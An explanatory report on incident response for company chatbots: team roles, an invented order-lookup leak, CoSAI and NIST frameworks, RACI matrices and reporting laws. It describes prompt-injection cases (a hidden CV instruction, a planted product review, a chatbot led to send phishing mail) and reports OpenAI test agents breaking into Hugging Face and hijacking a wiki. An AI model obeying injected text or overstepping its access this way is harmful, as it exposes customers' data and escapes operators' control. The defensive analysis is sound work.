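# Who handles security incidents in company chatbots: responsibility, training and escalation

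## Chatbot security incidents and the people who handle them

A company chatbot is a program that customers or staff write or speak to. It answers using a language model, which is software that generates text by predicting what comes next. Shops use chatbots to answer questions about deliveries and returns, and many employers give staff one that searches internal documents. Most of these companies get the model from another company, called the model provider. The company that offers the chatbot under its own name is called the deployer. When a chatbot's security fails, several teams, often in more than one company, each have part of the evidence and part of the power to stop the damage.

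### What a chatbot consists of

The model is one of a company chatbot's five parts. The second is the system prompt, the deployer's written instructions on what the model should talk about and what it should refuse. The third is connected data, the help pages, policies or customer records that software fetches and gives the model with each question. The fourth is tools, which let the chatbot act as well as answer. Common examples are looking up an order, updating a profile and emailing a copy of the conversation (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). The fifth is the chat window that people see, along with the ordinary web software behind it, which keeps track of who has logged in.

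An incident can begin in any of the five, and the visible conversation rarely shows which. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, therefore advises companies in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) to log the user's text, the model's raw answer, the documents fetched, every tool call and the identity behind each request.

### Attacks, leaks and help with harm

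Chatbot security incidents are of three kinds. In an attack, someone makes the chatbot act against its operator's wishes. In a leak, the chatbot reveals information to someone with no right to see it, whether or not anybody intended that. In misuse, a user asks the chatbot for help preparing serious harm, such as a weapon or a hacking campaign, and the chatbot may be working exactly as built.

Official categories are not yet settled. In *AI Incident Management*, a workshop presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. A leak could fall into either category, because an attacker or a programming mistake can cause it. NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson,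 Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses an older definition from US law, under which an incident either endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. Planning a crime with a chatbot's help fits only the second part of this definition. Whether a security team handles such a case may therefore depend on how the company has worded its acceptable-use policy.

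The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. The candidate needs no access to the system beyond being able to submit a CV.

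The weakness exists because a model receives the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Database software once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which words typed into a web form ran as commands. Programmers fixed it by making the database treat such input strictly as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix, and he advises companies to limit what a model can do if an attacker manipulates it. If the model controls a tool, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

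Heaton, a technology consultant, retells the case of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Without having to break into a server, he forged an email sender's address so that a chatbot took him for a genuine customer, then used the transcript feature to make it send what was in effect a phishing email from the company's own support address.

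It is harder to say how often prompt injection does real damage. In August 2026 OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not make the list on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injection were rarer than practitioners fear, or if companies often failed to recognise it. For disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second, practitioners' fears roughly match the recorded incidents.

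### What each team sees and can change

Job titles vary, but five functions recur in companies that run chatbots.

| Function | What it usually sees | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Code, logs, fetched documents, tool calls | Instructions, filters, access checks, the version in use |
| Product | Patterns of use, complaints in bulk, the commercial cost of switching a feature off | What the chatbot is for and which features stay on |
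| Compliance, with legal and privacy | Legal duties, contracts, the kinds of personal data involved | Notices to regulators and customers, contract terms, approval of risky uses |
| Customer support | Single complaints, often with a screenshot | The reply to the customer, and the label and destination of the report |
| Security team | Alerts, attack patterns across systems, outside researchers' reports | The severity rating, the investigation, emergency restrictions |

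Support staff can change the least about a chatbot, but they are often the first to hear when something goes wrong. Microsoft's security blog notes that many organisations do not yet monitor their AI systems for odd output, so they may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints. Older incident response practice gives support staff only a small role. Nelson and colleagues list leaders, incident handlers, technology staff, lawyers, press officers, human resources, building security and the owners of affected systems among those who take part. They do not list customer support, although they do want companies to take outsiders' reports seriously. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* includes customer support among the functions that need a way to contact one another in place before an incident.

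A report from any of these people starts as a claim that something odd happened. Triage is judging how serious the problem is and which team should handle it. Escalation passes it to someone with more authority or the right expertise. (In NIST's guide, "escalation" means only adding resources or time, and involving higher management is "elevation". In everyday usage, "escalation" covers both.) Containment stops an incident from spreading, often well before anyone understands the cause. A playbook is a written set of steps for handling one type of incident, so that staff do not have to improvise.

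The accountable owner is the one person or team that must answer for an outcome, even if others do the work. Companies often record this in a RACI matrix, a table showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example for taking a model offline, an engineer is responsible for doing it, the incident commander (the person directing the response) is accountable, legal and compliance staff are consulted, and communications staff are informed. The distinction between responsibility and accountability matters most when the task is unpleasant. For example, an engineer who knows how to switch off a chatbot that brings in sales may reasonably wait for someone else to take the blame for doing so.

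Shared ownership means that several teams inside one company are responsible for the same system, as when product staff write the chatbot's instructions and engineers maintain its tools. If they disagree, a manager above both teams can decide. Shared responsibility means that separate companies divide security duties between them, with a contract but no common manager. Nelson and colleagues want that contract to specify who passes information to whom and who may act on whose behalf.

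Deployers and providers also have different powers. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a deployer can disable the affected application and contact its provider, while the provider can cut off access to the model or return to an earlier version. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong?* describes a hypothetical prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot expose personal details from a connected database. The Coalition says the response in such cases often stalls because nobody has clear authority across all the companies involved. It bases this argument on a scenario and presents its own framework as the remedy, so the example helps explain how a response could stall but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

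### Four intervals and one invented complaint

The time it takes to respond to an incident has four parts. The first, noticing, lasts from the start of the fault or attack until someone at the company receives a sign of it. The second, reaching the right team, ends when the report gets to people who recognise the problem and can act on it. The third, deciding, ends when someone with authority orders action. The fourth, repairing, ends when the cause is gone, and containment normally happens early in this part.

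In an invented example, a furniture retailer releases a faulty new order-lookup tool for its chatbot at 09:00 on a Monday. At 15:00, a customer tells support that she asked the chatbot about her lamp and it showed her a stranger's name, address and sofa order. The company took six hours to notice the problem because its monitoring software recorded every lookup as successful and raised no alarm.

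None of the categories in the support agent's menu fits, so she picks "wrong answer", which sends the report to the product team's queue. On Tuesday morning a product manager types in the same question, gets the correct order and almost closes the ticket. To be safe, he asks an engineer, who finds the original conversation in the logs and sees that the lookup tool returned a real order belonging to someone else. The engineer calls the security team at 11:00. The report has taken 20 hours to reach the right team, most of it spent waiting, and has gone through two reassignments (moves from one team to another after the first assignment).

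The security lead wants to switch order lookup off. The product manager expects that to jam the phone lines, and neither is sure who is allowed to decide. At 13:00, after two hours, the head of product agrees to switch it off.

At 13:20 the engineer disables the tool and the leak stops. The permanent fix takes until 13:00 on Thursday, which makes the repair interval 48 hours. The model had miscopied one digit of the customer's order number, and the tool had returned whatever order matched. The new version uses ordinary code to check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) states the general rule: "Never rely on AI to make access control decisions."

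Time to mitigate, the usual measure of speed, ends when the effects stop, but published figures differ on when it begins. The retailer took 28 hours and 20 minutes counted from the faulty release, or 22 hours and 20 minutes counted from the customer's complaint. A security team that starts counting when it is called would report 2 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves out the night the complaint spent in the wrong queue.

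A good response has to be accurate and thorough as well as fast. Responders have to rate severity correctly, because a wrong answer and a leaked home address call for different people. According to Microsoft's guidance, severity for AI systems depends heavily on who is affected and how, so a false answer about medicine is more severe than a false answer to a trivia question. Responders also have to contain the whole incident. For the retailer, that means searching the logs for every mismatched order since Monday morning and accounting for any transcripts the chatbot may have emailed, since shutting it off won't recall them. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search can leave an incident running elsewhere indefinitely. The company also has to notify affected customers, and regulators where the law requires it, early enough for the notice to be useful.

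The last step is to make sure the incident does not recur. An ordinary software test can confirm that the retailer's new access check works. For a change to the model's instructions, passing one test is weak evidence because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Microsoft recommends a period of monitoring after each stage of the repair.

These criteria can conflict with speed. Microsoft's solution is to divide the work into stages. Staff should be able to take some containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. They then block similar cases more broadly within a day and fix the source over days or weeks. By that standard, the retailer did well once it had declared an incident, but its problems arose before then.

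### Why chatbot reports go astray

The product manager's failed attempt to reproduce the complaint is typical. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a model generally won't give the same output twice, even for identical input, and urges companies to keep the raw output. Someone who cannot reproduce a fault is tempted to dismiss the report, and the evidence may not last. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), by a lawyer who advises companies on data incidents, warns that companies can lose prompts, outputs, session context, the chatbot's stored memory and its tool-call history before they think to save them. Many AI systems log little and delete early for good privacy reasons, and Microsoft advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and keeping evidence before they need the logs.

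The stranger's sofa came from a faulty tool, but the same symptom could have had other causes. The model might have made the order up, in which case no personal data leaked and whoever is responsible for answer quality should handle it. The web software might have mixed up two customers' sessions, or someone might have added a spreadsheet of orders to the connected help pages by mistake. The customer might have been an attacker trying out order numbers. Each cause would fall to a different team, and a support agent with only a screenshot cannot tell which one is right. The fault also need not lie in the model. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers used HTML pop-ups to get round a protective mode in ChatGPT and reach a user's chat history.

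Attacks can look like customer service conversations. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a car dealership whose visitors talked its chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, an exchange that reads like a customer haggling. David C argues that filters for known attack phrases help only a little because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. He suggests watching for failed tool calls instead, since attackers usually need several tries, but those failures appear in engineering logs, away from the support desk.

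Some incidents go unreported because nobody has detected them. Over five months in 2026, the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys. He gave each secret to only one provider, so any later attempt to use it would show where it had leaked. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), three providers had been breached without knowing it, so they could not have alerted the companies whose chatbots relied on them.

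## How published guidance divides the work

The furniture retailer in the invented example lost two hours because neither its security lead nor its product manager knew who could switch off order lookup. Several organisations have published advice on how to decide who has that authority before an incident. Much of the advice consists of questions that each company must answer for itself. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also offers answers, in tables of roles and sample playbooks.

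### Questions a policy has to answer

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents advice first issued in 2024 by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies. It lists nine topics for an AI incident policy. Four concern people: who takes part in the response, who makes decisions during the incident, who is accountable for the response, and who will revise the policy. The other five are procedures that staff need to know: how to triage a report, how to reproduce and verify a fault, when to watch an attacker and when to cut them off, how to record who has handled the affected systems and data, and what to tell people during and after the incident.

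The retailer had no answer to the second question, and its only procedure for verifying a complaint was to type the same words into the chatbot again. Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before launch, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and someone has to decide what the system does in the meantime. The retailer's plan could have been a single line saying that if the chatbot shows anyone another customer's data, staff turn off order lookup and leave the rest running.

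Brennen's advice covers accidents as well as attacks. In-Q-Tel helped analyse 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. The incidents all predate ChatGPT, so the share for today's chatbots may be quite different.

NIST's general guide is less specific than the 2012 edition it replaced. In 2012, a separate team could handle most incidents within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people across the organisation and outside it. They dropped the detailed procedures because these change too often and vary too much between organisations. The guide instead lists outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three cover preparation. A retailer can use these outcomes to check its plan for gaps, but it has to name the people responsible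 itself.

In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon announced two workstreams to develop more specific advice on AI, which NIST's Information Technology Laboratory will run with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One will update existing incident response practice for attacks on AI systems. The other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. The retailer's original leak, in which a model miscopied one digit, would not fit well into either workstream because it involved no attacker and posed no national-scale threat to safety.

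The announcement came at a workshop that included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, which use tools to carry out several steps with little human approval. NIST promised that the workshop's results would inform future guidelines but gave no dates. As of early December 2026, no draft from either workstream appears to be public.

### The incident framework, phase by phase

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework*, published in October 2025, has five phases, starting with preparation. In this phase, a company lists every model it uses, along with each model's owner, data and risks, and then decides who has authority to do what and at what threshold they must act. The Coalition suggests a response team of AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts, legal and compliance experts, business representatives and communications specialists.

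Customer support is missing from that list. Yet in the second phase, detection and analysis, the Coalition wants channels for user complaints, internal reports and suppliers' alerts, though it doesn't say who should staff the one for complaints. In its announcement, CoSAI (2025) recommended the framework to security leaders, analysts, engineers and compliance officers, so the support agent who filed a leaked address under "wrong answer" has no obvious role in the plan and probably doesn't have a copy. Once a report arrives, responders confirm that it is a security incident, work out which users and data it affects, and prioritize it by severity, spread, legal exposure and harm to customers.

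Containment, the third phase, depends on how the chatbot works. If it remembers earlier conversations, responders reset its memory. If it fetches documents, they quarantine the suspect source, and if it has tools, they disable them. The Coalition calls for forensic copies before any of these steps, because resetting the memory destroys evidence. But if data is still leaking, more customers may be exposed while responders make the copies. The framework has no rule for this trade-off, so someone needs the authority to decide on the spot.

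In the fourth phase, eradication and recovery, engineers remove the cause, try to repeat the attack, and restore the service in stages, with leaders approving the main steps. A review follows within one or two weeks to find weaknesses in the system rather than people to blame, and every resulting action gets an owner and a deadline.

The framework's RACI matrix covers five activities and four roles. The engineer does the work of declaring an incident, taking a model offline and producing the final review, and the incident commander is accountable for all three. The engineer is accountable for the technical investigation. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for external communications, which the communications team carries out. The Coalition offers the matrix as an example to adapt, and a company would need to adapt it a good deal. It has no row for receiving a report or judging its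 severity, and at the retailer it took 20 hours for the complaint to reach someone who could judge its severity.

Another RACI matrix in the same framework divides the work of writing and maintaining playbooks among security architects, security operations staff, IT operations, service architects, developers and product managers. Product managers are accountable for a playbook's severity, impact and priority ratings, although security operations staff assign them. Two of the eight tasks have no accountable party. The matrix also has no incident commander, so a company that adopts both tables has to work out how their roles correspond.

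The six sample playbooks come in a format that software can run. In the one for prompt injection, a scanner checks users' messages, fetched documents and the chatbot's configuration against known attack templates. If it finds a match, the next step depends on where the text came from:

- For a user's message, the software suspends the session and asks a person to review it.
- For a fetched document, it filters the document or removes content from it.
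- For the chatbot's own configuration, it takes the chatbot offline.

All three routes end with an alert to the security operations centre and an entry in the incident log. If the scanner finds nothing, the playbook ends.

That last branch is a serious weakness. David C's argument that attackers can reword a request endlessly applies to any scanner that relies on known templates, and a customer's complaint can't trigger this playbook. The Coalition's own template calls for severity criteria and a communication plan in every playbook, but the prompt injection sample has neither. The samples also disagree on whom to alert. The sample for attacks on a chatbot's stored memory alerts an "AI security response team", which many companies won't have.

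### Five layers and several companies

The incident framework only briefly covers the division of work between companies. Providers look after the model, its infrastructure and standard safeguards, while the companies that use it control prompts, filter the application's inputs and outputs, and detect incidents. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is more detailed, dividing an AI system into five layers and describing eight kinds of participant, from data providers to end users. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI applies this rule to its hypothetical chatbot leak.

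| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable for what in the chatbot leak |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Legal duties, policies, approved uses | Deployer: incident response procedures |
| Information | Data, its sensitivity, and access to it | Deployer: classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may reach |
| Application | The chatbot's code, filters, tools and data connections | Application developer: safeguards, input checks and data access controls |
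| Platform | Hosting and running the model | Platform provider: keeping one customer's systems separate from another's |
| Model provider | Building, training and testing the model | Model provider: the model's susceptibility to injection, and documentation of known weaknesses |

One company can occupy several layers. The furniture retailer built its own chatbot, so it is both deployer and application developer. CoSAI's template for a governance committee comes closest to dividing the work among internal teams. Compliance or legal staff lead on the first layer, operations or security on the second, application developers on the third, infrastructure staff on the fourth and supplier managers on the fifth. The template doesn't include customer support either.

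One of CoSAI's own tables fits poorly with its rule of one accountable party. The table assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches a model. When a company builds on a rented platform, it is accountable for the system prompt and for what its users type, but accountability for fetched documents is "shared". An attacker who cannot change the system prompt may still be able to plant instructions in a document, so accountability is least clear at one of the more likely points of entry.

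Autonomy causes a similar problem. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, which only provides information, to level 5, which makes decisions across several domains for people to review afterwards. The user or their organisation is accountable for what the agent does at levels 0 and 1, and the application developer is accountable at levels 2 and 3. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. A support chatbot that looks up orders unprompted could sit at level 3 or level 4, depending on how closely staff watch it, so a change in staffing could change who is accountable even if the software stays the same.

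CoSAI is more definite about who may stop an agent. In its example table, senior operations staff pause the agent within a minute of a policy breach, the incident commander halts it within ten seconds of a safety violation, and the chief information security officer or another executive orders an emergency shutdown. Ten seconds is too short for a person to hear about a problem and decide what to do, so in practice the commander would have to authorise an automatic halt in advance. A company would also have to decide beforehand whether a leaked address counts as a policy breach or a safety violation, because that determines who acts. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI wants companies to test the off switch every month or after each new release, and surveys of shutdown testing can show whether they do.

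None of this is evidence that the advice works. CoSAI promises that clear accountability will eliminate finger-pointing and speed up suppliers' responses, but it has measured neither. CoSAI (2026) credits contributors from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic, IBM and others. These companies have first-hand experience of the problems, but several also have a commercial interest in where a model provider's accountability ends. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts from industry, government and civil society, who judged incident response frameworks and playbooks the third most cost-effective of the AI security priorities, though not among the ten most important. This ranking also reflects opinion about what should help. Testing whether the guidance makes responses faster or better would require comparing companies that follow it with companies that don't, or the same company before and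 after adopting it.

### A worked matrix for a leaking chatbot

CoSAI provides a sample prompt for companies to give to a language model along with the framework: when a prompt injection causes a leak, who is responsible for detection, containment, removal of the cause and the lessons afterwards? A retailer would want almost exactly this question answered, but CoSAI does not publish an answer.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot also reads product reviews. An attacker posts a sofa review containing a hidden instruction to look up recent orders and include them in the answer. A shopper asks whether the sofa is comfortable, sees three strangers' names and addresses, and complains to support. The matrix below assigns the response to the retailer's five functions, with the security lead as incident commander. R means responsible, A accountable, C consulted and I informed.

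| Task | Support | Product | Engineering | Security lead | Compliance and legal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | A, R | – | – | I | – | Illustration |
| Judge severity | C | C | C | A, R | C | Illustration |
| Switch off a tool or the chatbot | I | I | R | A | C | Coalition for Secure AI; support and product are illustration |
| Preserve conversation logs | I | – | R | A | C | Illustration |
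| Notify regulators | – | I | I | C | A, R | Adapted from the Coalition's row on external communications |
| Answer customers | R | I | I | C | A | Adapted from the same row, with support in place of communications staff |
| Approve the restart | I | C | R | A | C | Illustration |

The published frameworks fully settle few of these cells. The Coalition wants companies to keep logs and to get leaders' approval before restoring a service, but does not say who must do either. Going by its playbook table, product managers would be accountable for rating severity. The illustration gives that job to the security lead because a product manager who rates an incident as severe may have to switch off their own product. For the same reason, it makes security responsible for the restart. A company could reasonably choose differently, for instance by requiring both the product manager and the security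 lead to sign off, but this would add delay when they disagree.

Consultation can cause delay too. If the complaint arrives on a Saturday night, the security lead should be able to disable order lookup, or any other single tool, and consult a lawyer afterwards. The retailer should still consult its lawyers before notifying regulators, because the law sets the deadlines and the lawyers know when they begin.

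On paper, the matrix would have prevented both reassignments and the two-hour argument in the retailer's original incident. The support agent would have told the security lead directly, the security lead would have ordered the shutdown, and the product manager would only have been informed. But this depends on the agent being trained to recognise a stranger's address as a security matter. The matrix also would not have shortened the six hours before anyone complained.

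### Who answers for what the chatbot did

In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026), an independent researcher, disputes that such a table can settle who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Iyer argues that engineering managers inherited their methods from software in which the same input gives the same output, changes arrive as recorded releases, and each component has an owner to whom faults can be traced. Agents, on this account, break all three assumptions. A harmful action may involve the model, the person who wrote the prompt, the owner of the tool and the manager who approved its use, and Iyer writes that "no standard RACI cleanly resolves it".

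Iyer supports the argument with a model of three types of team: conventional, mixed and "AI-native", meaning one that runs autonomous agents. For each failure in a set of scenarios, a team gets 0 to 2 points each for how well it could detect, contain and escalate the failure, for a maximum of 6. The AI-native team totaled 2 or less on five failures, and the other two teams never scored that low. Four of those five failures had no owner to escalate to. All five low scores disappeared when Iyer gave the AI-native team named owners for what each tool is supposed to do, the chain of actions an agent takes, and the boundary where other teams use the AI-native team's output.

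These scores come from the model's assumptions, not observations of real teams. Iyer assumes that AI-native teams lack those three owners, and acknowledges that the main result disappears without that assumption. A panel of three senior engineering managers found nearly all the scenarios familiar or plausible. That suggests the failures are realistic, but three people cannot establish how often real teams lack an owner for them.

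The objection fails for all seven rows of the worked matrix because each row is a task, and a company can assign a task without knowing why the chatbot misbehaved. For example, the security lead can order a shutdown before anyone has determined whether the model or the lookup tool caused the problem.

An eighth row, "answer for the leak", would be harder to assign. The provider's model followed an instruction in a product review. Product staff wrote a system prompt that didn't prevent this, engineers built a tool that returned orders without checking who was asking, and a manager approved the launch. CoSAI's layers would make most of them responsible for a component, but nobody responsible for the leak as a whole. Each could fix their own part or argue that another part should be fixed first.

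Iyer's scenarios also show that the matrix has no row for reversing what the chatbot set in motion. Suppose the hidden instruction had also made the chatbot change delivery addresses, and the warehouse had already shipped the sofas. Engineers could restore the chatbot to an earlier version, but that would not bring back the sofas. The matrix has no column for the warehouse either. The retailer could add both if someone noticed the gap before the incident.

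Published guidance seems to support naming one accountable owner for each system before launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposes an "Agent Owner" who can delegate work but remains ultimately accountable for everything an agent does. CoSAI makes a similar point with an invented example in which a purchasing agent commits a financial firm to terms the agent had no authority to accept. CoSAI argues that the firm should have decided who would be accountable for such a failure before deploying the agent.

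At the retailer, the head of product might sign as the chatbot's owner. She would be accountable for the leak whichever component had failed, decide what to repair first, and handle anything the matrix had missed, including the sofas. The security lead would keep the power to switch the chatbot off. This answers most of Iyer's objection. Iyer's own remedy is similar, but it names an owner for each exposed part of the system instead of one for the whole. Under either version, owners need the authority to order repairs and fund them. Without it, an owner can be blamed for an incident but can do little to speed up the response.

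The reply is weaker when the system belongs to more than one company. Iyer wants the team that runs an agent and the team that uses its output to jointly name the owner of the boundary between them, which is difficult even inside one firm. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI recommends contract clauses on who is accountable for the outcome. If the retailer had rented a finished chatbot, its head of product could take the chat window off the website within minutes, but she might need the supplier's logs to learn whose addresses had leaked, and the supplier's staff do not report to her.

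## What laws and AI developers' policies require

A legal deadline was probably running while the retailer's complaint sat in the product team's queue through Monday night. Guidance lets companies set their own pace, but several laws require them to report an incident to an authority within a fixed number of hours or days. The main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only the GDPR is likely to matter to a shop with a chatbot, because the other three mostly concern companies that build AI models or use AI for sensitive decisions.

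### Seventy-two hours for personal data

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. If the furniture retailer sells in the EU, it is the controller of its customers' order data, no matter who supplied the chatbot's model. A personal data breach includes any security failure that discloses personal data to the wrong person, by accident or through an attack, so the faulty lookup tool caused one.

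Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller can submit an incomplete report first and add the missing information later. If the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, the controller only has to record it. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people too, without undue delay but with no fixed deadline. Fines for violations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

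The deadline depends on what "aware" means. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its breach notification guidelines that a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly first. But in an example close to the retailer's case, an outsider reports receiving a customer's data by mistake and supplies evidence, and the Board treats the controller as aware at once. The Board also expects companies to have procedures for getting such reports to the right managers, so the retailer would struggle to argue that the 72 hours begin only when a ticket reaches its lawyers.

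Privacy or legal staff usually prepare the notice. Many companies also have a data protection officer, who advises on it and deals with the authority, but the legal duty stays with the company.

A supplier that handles personal data on the controller's behalf must notify the controller of a breach without undue delay. The Board considers the controller aware of the breach once the supplier has reported it. If the supplier of a rented chatbot finds a leak on Monday and tells the retailer on Friday, the retailer still has its full 72 hours, but the people whose addresses leaked have already gone four days without a warning.

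The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches. Companies should check the proposal's status before relying on either figure.

### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and safety components of certain regulated products. These duties would cover the recruiter's CV-scoring system, which a candidate could manipulate with a hidden line of text, but not a chatbot that looks up sofa orders.

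Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The maker must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days if someone has died and within two if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the system's maker immediately.

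Most of this does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for those meant for public authorities. A recruitment chatbot that an employer launched in 2026 and never significantly redesigned might therefore never be covered.

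The regulation postponed the parts of the Act that define a high-risk system and set out the deployer's duties, but Article 73 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, Article 73's reporting duty is in force but does not yet apply to any systems. The Commission published draft guidance on the duty in September 2025 but had not issued a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the schedule in 2026. Once the duty starts to apply in practice, some companies that make both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will report to the EU's AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority.

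The reporting duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay". The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has told these providers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

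The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models turns "without undue delay" into numbers. A provider that signs has the following time for its first report, counted from when it learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
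- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The code also asks each provider to tell companies that build on its models how to report incidents to the provider. A provider can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but Article 55 still applies.

The code requires each provider to assign four separate responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how companies should interpret these duties. It focuses on the division of roles because it finds that this most needs clarification. It appeared in October 2026, more than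 a year after the code.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, agents built on two of its models had broken into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the break-in as reportable under EU law but warns that later incidents may not be.

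The other incident involved a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. OpenAI reported it to the EU, but TNW could not establish which obligation OpenAI was meeting (*OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Nothing was stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. TNW also notes that Article 55 covers models on the market, whereas OpenAI said it had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

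The AI Office can now ask companies for information they leave out. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission probably asked for the number of incidents because it couldn't tell from the reports it had received.

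### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

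Few chatbot incidents would have to be reported under these laws. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reporting only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. SB 53 also sets very high thresholds for catastrophic risk: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both thresholds.

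The paper compares these laws with its own broader set of criteria, which it tests on ten incidents. Even the broader criteria excluded a company's failure to escalate a credible warning about public safety, partly because one criterion is whether an incident needs an international response. This was a theoretical exercise, so it can show which incidents the definitions would miss, but not how often companies fail to report the incidents the definitions cover.

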